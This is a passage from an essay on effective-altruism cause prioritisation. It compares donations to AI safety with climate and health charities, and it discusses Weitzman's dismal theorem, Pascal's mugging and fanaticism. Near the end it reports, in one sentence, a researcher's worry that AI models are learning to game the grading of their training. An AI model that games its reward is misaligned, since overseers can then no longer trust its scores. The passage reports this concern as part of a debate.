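Open Philanthropy did fund some of this work at universities. Its *UC Berkeley Aging Research* (2017) announces $5 million over five years for Irina Conboy, whose planned research Open Philanthropy's advisers considered the most promising they had found in the field. Open Philanthropy also gave about $2.4 million to Steve Horvath at UCLA to study why chemical marks on DNA predict a person's age so accurately. In 2023 it gave Conboy's group another $3 million to study the effects of diluting the blood of mice.

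## Comparison with climate change

Few people comparing causes doubted that climate change was important, but those who ranked AI risk higher argued that climate change was less likely to end humanity and that an extra dollar would add little to the billions already going to it. Over the same years, some economists argued that the small chance of extreme warming should dominate climate policy, using reasoning much like the Singularity Institute's about AI.

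### The 2008 survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, where it also launched the book containing Yudkowsky's chapter. Participants gave their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100 in an informal survey, and *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the medians.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
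|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The medians suggest that participants expected a nuclear war to leave survivors but thought an AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone.

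The questionnaire did not ask about climate change, so the survey can't show that participants thought AI was more dangerous. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) lists climate among the conference topics, and several participants added climate disasters when invited to name other risks. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution and did not report how many people answered. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, which was partly about AI.

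### How advisers ranked the two causes

Around the time of the conference, Bostrom told EarthSky that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and social or economic collapse ranked high among nearer-term catastrophes (*Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*). He did not include climate change.

In January 2014, 80,000 Hours scored research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming) at 2 for importance, 3 for tractability and 4 for uncrowdedness. These scores were lower than those for global catastrophic risks on everything except tractability. The same page cited Giving What We Can's conclusion that work on global health was probably much more effective than cutting carbon emissions. *The four big challenges*, a later 80,000 Hours page, includes runaway climate change among the catastrophic risks but singles out AI as potentially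 especially dangerous and among the most neglected, with a handful of researchers and a couple of million dollars in funding.

In *Doing Good Better* (2015), William MacAskill wrote that most economists expected climate change to cost about 2% of world GDP, roughly a year's growth. He objected that this estimate covered only the most likely warming, of 2 to 4°C. He wrote that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave more than a 5% chance of warming above 6°C, and that the worst cases might cause civilisation to collapse. The harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide could therefore be much greater than the economists' figure of $32. *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA* (2019), a post that quotes the book at length, criticises it for nevertheless using the milder estimate in its ranking of causes.

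80,000 Hours' *New report* (2016) made the same expected-value argument for work on extreme warming, which it said could be very valuable even though the worst outcomes were unlikely. So people who ranked AI first were applying the same reasoning to both causes.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Weitzman (2009) gave this argument its best-known mathematical form in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He started with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's 2007 report put it at 3°C, with a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, but could not rule out much higher values. Weitzman combined the 22 studies behind that range and inferred a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

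Those figures leave out the methane and carbon dioxide that a warmer world would release from thawing soils. Weitzman added them with the standard feedback formula:

warming = 1.2°C / (1 − *g*)

Here *g* is the strength of the feedbacks, and 7°C corresponds to *g* = 0.828. One study estimated that the extra gases add 0.067 to *g*, which raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. The second increase is larger because a small change in *g* has more effect as *g* approaches 1. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C in about two centuries, numbers he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

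His main result does not depend on them. Scientists can learn a lot about the most likely outcomes from past data, but extremes are so rare that the data contain few or none. Scientists therefore can't be sure how widely the outcomes are spread. Allowing for every spread that is still possible produces a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only as a power of its severity. The harm grows exponentially with severity, so beyond some point it grows faster than the probability falls.

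Suppose, for example, that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people each time their consumption halves, and that the probability of *h* halvings is proportional to 1/*h*¹⁰. Each outcome then contributes to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future in proportion to 4^*h*/*h*¹⁰. This ratio is 4 for one halving, 0.0001 for ten, 0.1 for twenty and about 2,000 for thirty, and it keeps rising, so the total has no upper limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

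After thirty halvings, people would be living on a billionth of what they consume today, so the infinity comes from outcomes with no realistic meaning. Weitzman removed it by giving the survival of civilisation a large but finite value, λ. If λ is 1,000, people would give up about 1% of their consumption to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe. For a larger probability *p*, his example implies

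share of consumption worth giving up = *p*λ / (1 + *p*λ)

With *p* at 0.5% and λ at 1,000, this is 83%. With λ at 100, roughly what studies find for an individual life, it is 33%. The answer is finite but depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

Nordhaus (2010) replied in a draft paper that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form. A weaker version of the theorem holds even if the expected harm is finite: an analysis that excludes the worst outcomes may leave out most of that harm.

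### Why climate change and not AI?

The same mathematics could apply to any catastrophe with no clear upper limit. Weitzman listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation, "runaway computer systems" and strangelets (hypothetical particles that might destroy the Earth). He thought climate change was more worrying than any of them, but admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition".

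He defended it with two examples. Genetically modified crops are unlikely to take over the wild because countless genetic combinations have already gone through natural selection. Astronomers know the orbits of asteroids and how often they have hit Earth in the past. Weitzman estimated that a climate catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening was roughly 10,000 times as likely as a large asteroid impact over the same two centuries (his inputs give 5,000). Warming, by contrast, was unprecedented, and there was little experience or theory to limit how bad it could be.

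Weitzman did not discuss runaway computers, but by his own test they belong with climate change, since people had no experience of superintelligent AI and no theory that limited the damage it could do. Yudkowsky had also called the lack of data a reason for more worry. But Weitzman could take his probabilities from 22 published studies, while the nearest equivalent for AI was the 5% median from the Oxford questionnaire.

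In *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios*, an extract from their book *Climate Shock*, Wagner and Weitzman (2015) mention AI in the form of robots that reproduce and take over the world. They write that this has never happened and that, if forced to give a probability, they would make it very, very small, but they cite no estimate. This is an odd argument from Weitzman, whose theorem warns against treating events as negligible because nobody has observed them.

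They give three reasons for putting climate change first. First, they estimate about a 10% chance of eventual warming above 6°C, which they consider an indisputable catastrophe. Second, current efforts fall enormously short of what the problem needs, whereas they think much is already being done about the other risks. Third, climate change has a precedent, since seas were up to 20 metres higher when carbon dioxide was last at today's level, over three million years ago.

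The precedent is good evidence that warming can transform the planet, but not that it can end humanity, since camels lived in the high Arctic at the time. The argument about effort favours AI. Wagner and Weitzman support it with the examples of nuclear terrorism and pandemics, on which governments spend heavily, but the entire AI safety field spent about $3.3 million in 2015. Their ranking of climate change above AI therefore depends almost entirely on the probability for which they give no evidence.

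The extract published as The Globalist's *Climate Change* notes that some people call its reasoning a variant of Pascal's Wager, an objection that AI researchers also often heard. It uses the term "Dismal Dilemma" instead.

### Could warming end humanity?

Weitzman expected warming of 10 to 20°C to destroy ecosystems and wipe out many species, but he modeled catastrophe as lost consumption, which does not necessarily mean human extinction. The difference between catastrophe and extinction matters greatly to a donor who counts all future people. A donor who counts only people alive now has another reason to discount Weitzman's extreme scenarios, because they are about two centuries away.

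Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* gives the fullest recent version of the claim that civilisation would survive climate change. He writes that the worst scenarios in the IPCC's latest report involve about 6°C of warming, which would leave most of the Earth habitable. He also argues that if the economy keeps growing by 2.5% a year, people in 75 years will be six times as rich as today, or 4.2 times as rich after a 30% loss of GDP. But extreme warming could slow or reverse that growth, so his argument works well for the most likely futures but less well for the unlikely ones that worried Weitzman.

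Warming could also make other catastrophes more likely. *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA* suggests that governments coping with more than 4°C of warming might find it harder to agree on disarmament. It also cites the researcher John Halstead, who accepts that warming might contribute to nuclear war but finds it hard to say exactly how. In the Oxford survey, the median chance that wars would cause extinction was 4%. If warming made such wars 10% more likely, it would add 0.4 percentage points to the risk of extinction, less than a tenth of the 5% for AI.

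80,000 Hours' current profile, *Climate change*, estimates that climate change is hundreds of times less likely than pandemics to cause extinction directly. Even with indirect effects included, it estimates that climate change is more than ten times less likely to cause extinction than nuclear war or pandemics. On these figures, most of the extinction risk from climate change would come through other dangers.

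There is little evidence for such low numbers. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, describe climate change as one of the most empirically well-studied risks, but most of that research concerns moderate warming. *Review of Climate Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* found very little quantitative work on warming of 4°C or more. Another post, *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile*, criticized 80,000 Hours for relying on Open Philanthropy reports based mainly on the IPCC's 2007 findings. It is reasonable to think AI is more likely than climate change to end humanity, but climate science has not established how much more likely.

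### What total spending hides

80,000 Hours' 2024 article *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* put annual spending on climate change at over a trillion dollars. Todd gives $1.6 trillion for all climate finance and $6–10 billion for philanthropy. Choosing one of Todd's figures over the other changes the result of Cotton-Barratt's formula by a factor of 160 to 270.

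Neither total is obviously right. A company that builds a solar farm does not use up the best opportunities for a charity that lobbies for research on neglected technologies, and may even create some by making clean energy cheaper and more popular. Climate philanthropy is now only about three to five times as large as AI safety philanthropy, because donors expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026.

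Donors can avoid much of this difficulty by estimating what it costs a particular charity to prevent a tonne of emissions. Giving What We Can's *Cool Earth* (2016) made this estimate for a charity that pays villages to keep their rainforest. Protecting an acre cost about $100 and reduced the chance of logging from 28% to 0.5%. Each acre held about 272 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the payment prevented 272 × 27.5% = 75 tonnes, at $1.34 per tonne. The cost fell to $0.38 per tonne if the villages also shielded the forest behind them.

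Giving What We Can then estimated that 258,200 tonnes of emissions cause one death. By this estimate, saving a life by reducing emissions cost $345,200, or $97,300 if the shielded forest was counted, compared with $3,461 for malaria nets. Giving What We Can warned that the estimate left out catastrophic warming, the main reason that MacAskill and 80,000 Hours had given for taking climate change seriously.

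Later estimates were much lower. According to SoGive's *Climate change donation recommendations*, Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors, estimated that future projects by Clean Air Task Force, an American advocacy group, would cost $0.29 a tonne, with a range of $0.03 to $5.50. *Cost effectiveness of climate change interventions* converts costs per tonne into costs per life using newer research that estimates one death per 4,434 tonnes. In *Can Climate Change Be More Cost-Effective than the Best GHD Interventions?*, Rethink Priorities examined funds that support risky projects with large possible gains, and counted deaths from heat and air pollution.

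| Estimate | Cost per tonne | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can, Cool Earth, protected forest | $1.34 | $345,200 |
| The same, with shielded forest | $0.38 | $97,300 |
| Founders Pledge's central figure, with newer death rate | $0.29 | $1,286 |
| Founders Pledge's pessimistic figure, with newer death rate | $5.50 | $24,387 |
| Rethink Priorities, climate funds | $0.50–3.50 | about $10,000 |

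The first estimate of the cost of saving a life is 268 times the lowest one. Cheaper emission cuts account for a factor of less than five, and the rest comes from assuming that each tonne of emissions kills 58 times as many people. With the newer death rate, even Cool Earth's $1.34 a tonne works out to about $5,900 per life saved. The early conclusion that climate charities were a hundred times less cost-effective than malaria nets owed more to one uncertain death rate than to how crowded the field was.

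Critics also thought Giving What We Can had looked at the wrong kind of charity. A commenter on *Why we have over rated Cool Earth* expected research and political work to do much better. It was also suggested in that discussion that nobody had examined the Cool Earth figures closely because climate charities did not seem competitive anyway. If so, the low ranking of climate charities made errors in that ranking less likely to be corrected.

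### Current estimates

Rethink Priorities still finds that health charities save more lives per dollar, at $1,600 to $2,550 per life. When it also counts economic damage, giving more weight to poor people's losses, it estimates that a dollar given to the climate funds does about $800 worth of good. Allowing for tipping points, such as self-sustaining permafrost thaw, raises this to about $1,000. If warming also slows economic growth, the figure rises to between $2,000 and $5,000. Coefficient Giving's benchmark for health grants was $2,000, but it has since halved this to $1,000, according to Stein (2026) in *New Research*.

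Stein, who runs the climate charity evaluator Giving Green, concludes that climate donations can now compete with global health. The manager of Founders Pledge's climate fund disputed this in the comments, though he had an incentive to agree. He objected that in the underlying model, the world still emits almost 20 billion tonnes a year in 2100 and keeps emitting far into the next century. Without discounting, most of the damage falls in that period, and he thought this alone could inflate the estimate fivefold or more. A fivefold correction would lower the estimate from 1,000 to 200, well below the benchmark. One of the Rethink Priorities researchers replied that their starting figure was near the middle of published estimates.

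The comparison with AI depends on extinction risk, which none of these figures account for. Suppose, for illustration, that the next two trillion tonnes of emissions carry a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction, with each tonne adding equally to the risk. If preventing a tonne of emissions costs $1, spending a million dollars would reduce the risk by one in two billion. Even on the sceptical donor's inputs described earlier, spending the same amount on AI safety would reduce the risk by about one in 37 million, over 50 times as much.

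Work on climate change would be as cost-effective as work on AI risk if climate change had about a 5% chance of causing extinction, or if a charity could prevent a tonne of emissions for two cents. A 5% chance seems much too high on present evidence, but two cents is close to Founders Pledge's most optimistic figure of three cents. Work on AI risk is more cost-effective on most plausible inputs because of the estimated risks and the cost of reducing them, not because of the trillion dollars of climate spending, which the calculation leaves out.

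### Competition for attention

There is some evidence that effective altruists gave climate change little attention, but none that AI was the cause. The 2019 post identified only one interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that discussed cutting emissions at length, and raised the concern that this put off newcomers. Based on many conversations, Stein reports that early employees of AI companies, whose donations many charities now expect, seldom prioritize climate change. That does not show that they would have given to climate charities if they had never worried about AI. Giving Green itself expects to make about $34 million in new grants in 2026.

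Stein sees the lack of interest as an opportunity. If AI employees fully fund the best projects in other causes, the climate projects they pass over will become better value by comparison.

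## The Pascal's mugging objection

With the sceptical donor's inputs, a million dollars for AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 37 million, so a gift of $1,000 lowers it by about one in 37 billion. Critics compared donors who act on such odds to the victim in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment Yudkowsky himself had invented, in which a stranger gets someone's money by promising an enormous benefit that will almost certainly never come.

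### The mugger's offer

The name refers to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) replaced the infinite reward with a very large finite number. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that, if refused, he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

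Yudkowsky was thinking about AI design rather than charity. A common formal version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it, so a hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits starts at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. But a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, so a mugger can raise the stakes far faster than the probability falls. An AI that followed this rule and maximised expected value would let such threats determine everything it did. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he couldn't say what rule justified refusing.

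The usual answer to Pascal's wager does not resolve Pascal's mugging. That answer is that some other god might punish the believer, and since both payoffs are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel out. One reader similarly objected that the mugger might kill the people even if he got the money. But unless he is exactly as likely to kill them if paid as if not, the difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, still outweighs everything else.

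*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to return tomorrow with ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, and Pascal sensibly answers that he trusts the larger promise much less. The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep a promise of any size at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which are worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. His mistake was arguably to name a single probability for promises of every size, which he had refused to do when the mugger was offering money.

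### Karnofsky and Beckstead in 2010

People who call a donation a Pascal's mugging may be objecting that its chance of success is tiny. They may also mean that nobody knows the chance, which is a different complaint. A lottery ticket has tiny but known odds, while the founder of a new company may not know the odds and may have no reason to think them tiny. Critics may also share Karnofsky's worry that the argument for donating would sound just as good whatever the facts were.

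Karnofsky raised the objection in August 2010, in the comments on GiveWell's blog. One of his criteria for a worthwhile project was that it should affect human survival enough that acting on it would not mean falling for Pascal's mugging. Beckstead took this as an objection to small odds and replied with the example of voting. In some swing states, one vote has about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an American presidential election, yet it would be unreasonable to call voting in an important election a mugging. He thought that cutting existential risk by one percentage point mattered more than a good election result, so paying for a one-in-10-million chance of that cut, which lowers the risk by one in a billion overall, would not be a mugging either.

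Beckstead conceded that the voting analogy was imperfect because many other people vote, whereas few were likely to work on existential risk. A difference more relevant to Karnofsky's worry is that researchers can estimate the odds of a decisive vote from polls and past elections, but they have no past cases of averted AI catastrophes to draw on.

Karnofsky replied that he did not object to low probabilities in themselves. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion untimely deaths, which is one death in expectation, if he had high confidence in the figure. By a mugging he meant a case where he knew only that the probability seemed very low and the supposed stakes were huge. He felt he lacked the mental precision to name a probability low enough to justify refusing, even though paying would be foolish.

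Beckstead answered that people can often put a lower limit on a probability they cannot estimate. He did not know how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he was confident the chance was at least one in 1,000 and so should be willing to bet at those odds. He thought many existential risks surely had a probability above one in a million, or even one in 1,000, and that the comparison with a mugging would fail if people could reduce such a risk even slightly. He added that ignoring the risks was also a choice, and could be a big mistake.

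His argument establishes a lower limit on the danger, but not on what a donation achieves. Karnofsky wrote in his next comment that he could not comfortably place the Singularity Institute's chance of success above any threshold, not even one over ten to the power of 3↑↑↑↑3. He allowed that someone who was confident of a chance above 0.01% would reach a different conclusion. A 0.01% chance of saving seven billion people is worth 700,000 lives. At $1,000 a life, roughly GiveWell's figure for VillageReach at the time, even that small a chance would justify spending $700 million, over a thousand times the Institute's income in 2009.

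Taken literally, Karnofsky's threshold is far too low, since nothing he knew about the Institute could justify such confidence that it would fail. But his objection did not depend on the threshold, because a charity that is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one has no expected benefit, even if neither probability is tiny. He later expressed his distrust of unknown odds in statistical terms, and he repeated the objection in his 2012 critique of the Institute.

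### Yudkowsky rejects tiny probabilities too

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, complained that critics used the comparison to Pascal's wager carelessly, hearing of a huge payoff and assuming that the probability must be tiny. His main example was cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Critics would call it a Pascal's wager as soon as someone mentioned a thousand extra years of life, without asking how likely it was to work.

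Yudkowsky (2013) goes further in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, writing that anyone who plans a life around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail in practice. He rejects all arguments for reducing existential risk that multiply tiny probabilities by large stakes. He argues that because so many powerful technologies are coming, if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, another should have a larger chance. He thinks people should work on AI because it is a serious danger and they have a serious chance of reducing it.

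Yudkowsky also warns against making up small probabilities. He tells how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. Fermi called them a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky's point is that known physics gave Fermi no reason to go as low as ten per cent, not that people should multiply ten per cent by the size of the disaster. He suspects that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's answer, he would have said one per cent, or one in 10,000. People who refuse to act on small probabilities can escape any unwelcome conclusion by choosing a smaller number. Yudkowsky therefore rejects any rule of reasoning that would doom a planet that really was in danger.

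A note at the end of the post applies this to donations. A large project that either succeeds or fails always gives each extra dollar a very small share of the probability of success. Yudkowsky would call donating to such a project Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion. By that standard, Salamon's estimate is not Pascal's wager, since it gives current work a 7% chance of saving humanity, even though each dollar's share is only about one in 900 million.

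This is a good answer to people who object only to small numbers, since a vaccine programme could also look absurd if someone divided its effect by every cent in the budget. But the answer is not evidence for the 7%. Szilard's claim was easier to check than the Institute's, because physicists could look for the extra neutrons in a laboratory, while nobody in 2013 could run a comparable test of whether work on Friendly AI would prevent a catastrophe.

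### Hanson's leverage penalty

None of this solved the original puzzle about AI design. In a second post that year, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, discussed a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a huge number of others. If *X* people exist, a person picked at random has at most about a 100/*X* chance of being one of the handful who control what happens to all of them. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. It makes the size of the promise irrelevant, because

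expected lives affected = *X* × 100/*X* = 100

whatever number the mugger names. The penalty for complicated hypotheses then lowers the figure further, and only evidence can raise it. If the mugger produces something a billion times likelier to happen if he is honest than if he is lying, the value of paying him rises a billionfold, and it rises by the same amount whether he has promised to save a trillion people or 3↑↑↑3.

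Someone who applies the penalty rigidly becomes the Muggle of the post's title, named after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. The mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and the Muggle gives this a probability of one in a googolplex. Even after the mugger tears open the sky, the Muggle refuses to pay, because no human being could take in enough evidence to overcome such odds. A few days later, a colleague shows the Muggle some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The Muggle rejects them because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants, whose existence would then depend on people alive today.

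The numbers in arguments about existential risk are far smaller. Yudkowsky supposes that 10⁸⁰ centuries of life lie ahead, and that their fate depends on the hundred billion people who have ever lived. The leverage penalty gives anyone about a 10⁻⁶⁸ chance of being in that position. That is about the chance of getting one particular sequence in 226 coin tosses, and anyone who tosses a coin 226 times sees something that improbable happen. People can tell from their surroundings that they live on Earth before advanced AI, and Yudkowsky thinks this overcomes nearly all of the improbability. He would also give a stranger's claim to magical powers less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of being true, so he doesn't think Bostrom's mugger poses the original problem.

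However, evidence that we live on early Earth cannot show that a charity works, because donors to a useless charity and donors to an effective one see the same evidence. Yudkowsky thought applying the post to actual charities was probably a bad idea. He still felt nervous about someone who pays the mugger while believing that the offer is almost certainly false, and he called the general problem wide open. He also regretted coining the term "Pascal's mugging", because people now used it for the feeling of being mugged by any charity that claimed high stakes. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) makes the same complaint about popular usage, but looks for a principled reason to ignore some probabilities altogether.

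### Matthews and Alexander in 2015

Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who wrote sympathetically about effective altruism, brought the objection to a wider public. He attended a conference at Google's offices in Mountain View from July 31 to August 2, 2015, and wrote that he left worried in an article that NextBillion republished as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He reported that when he raised doubts about AI risk, people commonly answered that even a very small chance of reducing it was worth more than ending poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes his passage on muggings.

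Matthews replied with a hypothetical wizard who asks for $10 to cast a spell that will prevent human extinction. He gave the wizard a 0.00000000000000001% chance of telling the truth and calculated that paying would save 10³² lives in expectation. That probability gives 10³³ lives. Matthews seems to have left out a zero, because Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point gives 10³².

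He then argued that the people making these calculations could not know their inputs nearly well enough. A gift of $1,000 to MIRI might cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ future lives, or by so little that it would save only a ten-trillionth of a life. He did not believe anyone could tell which was right.

The blogger Scott Alexander counted the zeros in the smaller number and got 10⁻⁶⁶, although the product Matthews gave implies 10⁻⁶⁵. Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, invents a story to show how small this is. A researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air and a meteorite hits him. He lands on a building that terrorists then blow up. A newspaper settles on his face with news of an exact tie between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and he turns out to have won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander multiplies rough odds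 for each event, using the chance in any given second for the first three:

10⁻¹² × 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁵ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻⁶⁵

Anyone who uses 10⁻⁶⁶ is therefore saying that this story is ten times as likely as a $1,000 donation preventing a catastrophe. Alexander is right that nobody has grounds for such a number. But he adds that any figure low enough to defeat Bostrom's argument is hard to believe, which comes close to conceding Karnofsky's complaint. If no believable estimate can change the conclusion, the facts about AI and MIRI are irrelevant to it. Alexander would accept some of this. He points out that the same argument supports work on asteroids, whose odds of impact astronomers can calculate, and he thinks people who trust mathematics must sometimes accept strange results.

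Both numbers in the dispute were also far below the one that the Institute's own supporter had used. Salamon's figures imply that $1,000 cuts the risk by about one in 900,000, which is about a hundred billion times as large as 10⁻¹⁷. If she was right, the donation would save about 8,000 of the people now alive in expectation, and the case for it would not need to rely on 10⁵² future people. At 10⁻¹⁷, it would save less than a ten-millionth of a living person.

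Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, accused Matthews of confusing deep uncertainty with deep scepticism. Carey argued that someone who has no idea whether claims about AI are true should put their probability nearer to 50% than to one in a quadrillion. Carey also quoted Robert Wiblin, a speaker at the conference, who estimated that a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between one chance in 100,000 and one in 10 million of changing the result. Such low odds don't lead people to dismiss campaigning as a Pascal's mugging.

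Fifty per cent is a reasonable starting point for a question such as whether human-level AI is possible, but a poor one for whether a particular donation will be decisive. If one of a million researchers will make the crucial discovery and a donor has no idea which, the donor should give each a probability of one in a million. Alexander and Carey both said that the AI risk movement did not rely on tiny probabilities, and Carey noted that MIRI had disowned such arguments years earlier. This is consistent with what Matthews heard from conference-goers, who were not speaking for MIRI.

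### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that a large enough finite prize can always make a gamble better than a certain benefit, however large the benefit and however small the chance of winning. Maximising expected value is fanatical when there is no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be.

Beckstead, who had left the problem unsolved in his thesis, returned to it with the philosopher Teruji Thomas in a paper they circulated in 2021. They describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. This looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but it works with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², so the person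 will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to make all the trades. They call it timid to stop, because that means refusing a vastly larger prize to avoid a very slightly lower chance of winning. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022 that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. One problem he sees with rejecting it is that a person's choice between two charities must then depend on how well life went in distant places and times that neither charity can affect.

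A timid donor might, for example, value saving *n* lives at *n*/(*n* + 10 billion), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving ten billion people is then worth 0.5, and saving 10⁵² is worth almost exactly 1, only twice as much. This donor would rank charities roughly as someone who counts only people alive now would. They would also prefer saving ten billion people for certain to a 49% chance of saving any number, however large.

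Another approach is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the result then depends on how people divide the risk. As an EA Forum reference article points out, a risk of one in 100 per century is only about one in five billion per minute. Someone who ignored everything below one in a billion would take the risk seriously over the century but ignore it in every minute. Donations raise the same problem, because a dollar's share of the effect may fall below the threshold even when the whole programme's chance of success is well above it. Yudkowsky's answer is to judge the programme as a whole, which makes sense as long as other people fund the rest of it.

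A third approach is to be almost certain that the mugger is lying. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this as the most promising justification for refusing to pay, given Beckstead and Thomas's result, but concedes that such certainty will not rule out every long shot. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* tells someone in a pub that they should buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a realistic, though minute, chance that everyday actions affect it. Being certain that strangers lie about magic powers does not answer this argument, or that of a charity that relies on Bostrom's estimates of future lives.

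### When the danger is not tiny

Prominent researchers now give estimates of the danger that are too high to be called Pascalian. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high.

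Matthews has changed his mind about much of this too. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he admits to "whiffing it in 2015" and says he now takes the group's wild-seeming predictions much more seriously. For example, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would be $520 billion in 2026. Matthews notes that the actual figure was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion.

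A 10% risk of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. A billion dollars spent on AI safety would have to remove 1/4,000 of that risk to match the 200,000 lives it could save through health charities. This reasoning does not rely on tiny probabilities of disaster, and its conclusion depends on the facts. If the risk were one in a million, removing all of it for a billion dollars would save 8,000 people at $125,000 each, and the donor should give to health charities instead. Karnofsky's objection to arguments that work whatever the facts are still applies to anyone who would give to AI safety even then, because of 10⁵² future lives.

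His complaint about unknown odds also still applies, but now more to what a donation would achieve than to the danger itself. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and Christiano did not give a percentage. Even if both are right about the danger, the size of a risk does not show how much of it money can remove. A researcher may give a high estimate because safety work is falling behind, which could also be a reason to expect less from the next dollar. Christiano worried that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the grading. A donor needs to know whether a given project would change that.

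One commenter on the forum version of *The AI people have been right a lot* had once thought AI a "nothingburger". The commenter now agreed that the safety community had been right about AI's progress, but said that whether the community had changed the risk very much was a separate debate. The title of henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* raises the possibility that being right did harm. If early warnings drew talent and money into building AI, some of the donations that paid for them may have increased the danger.

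## Discounting uncertain estimates

In August 2011 Karnofsky gave a statistical argument for his distrust of unknown odds. He argued that before donors rely on a rough estimate of a charity's effect, they should make a Bayesian adjustment towards their earlier beliefs, even if the estimate is unbiased, meaning as likely to be too low as too high. He thought most people's adjustments were much too small.

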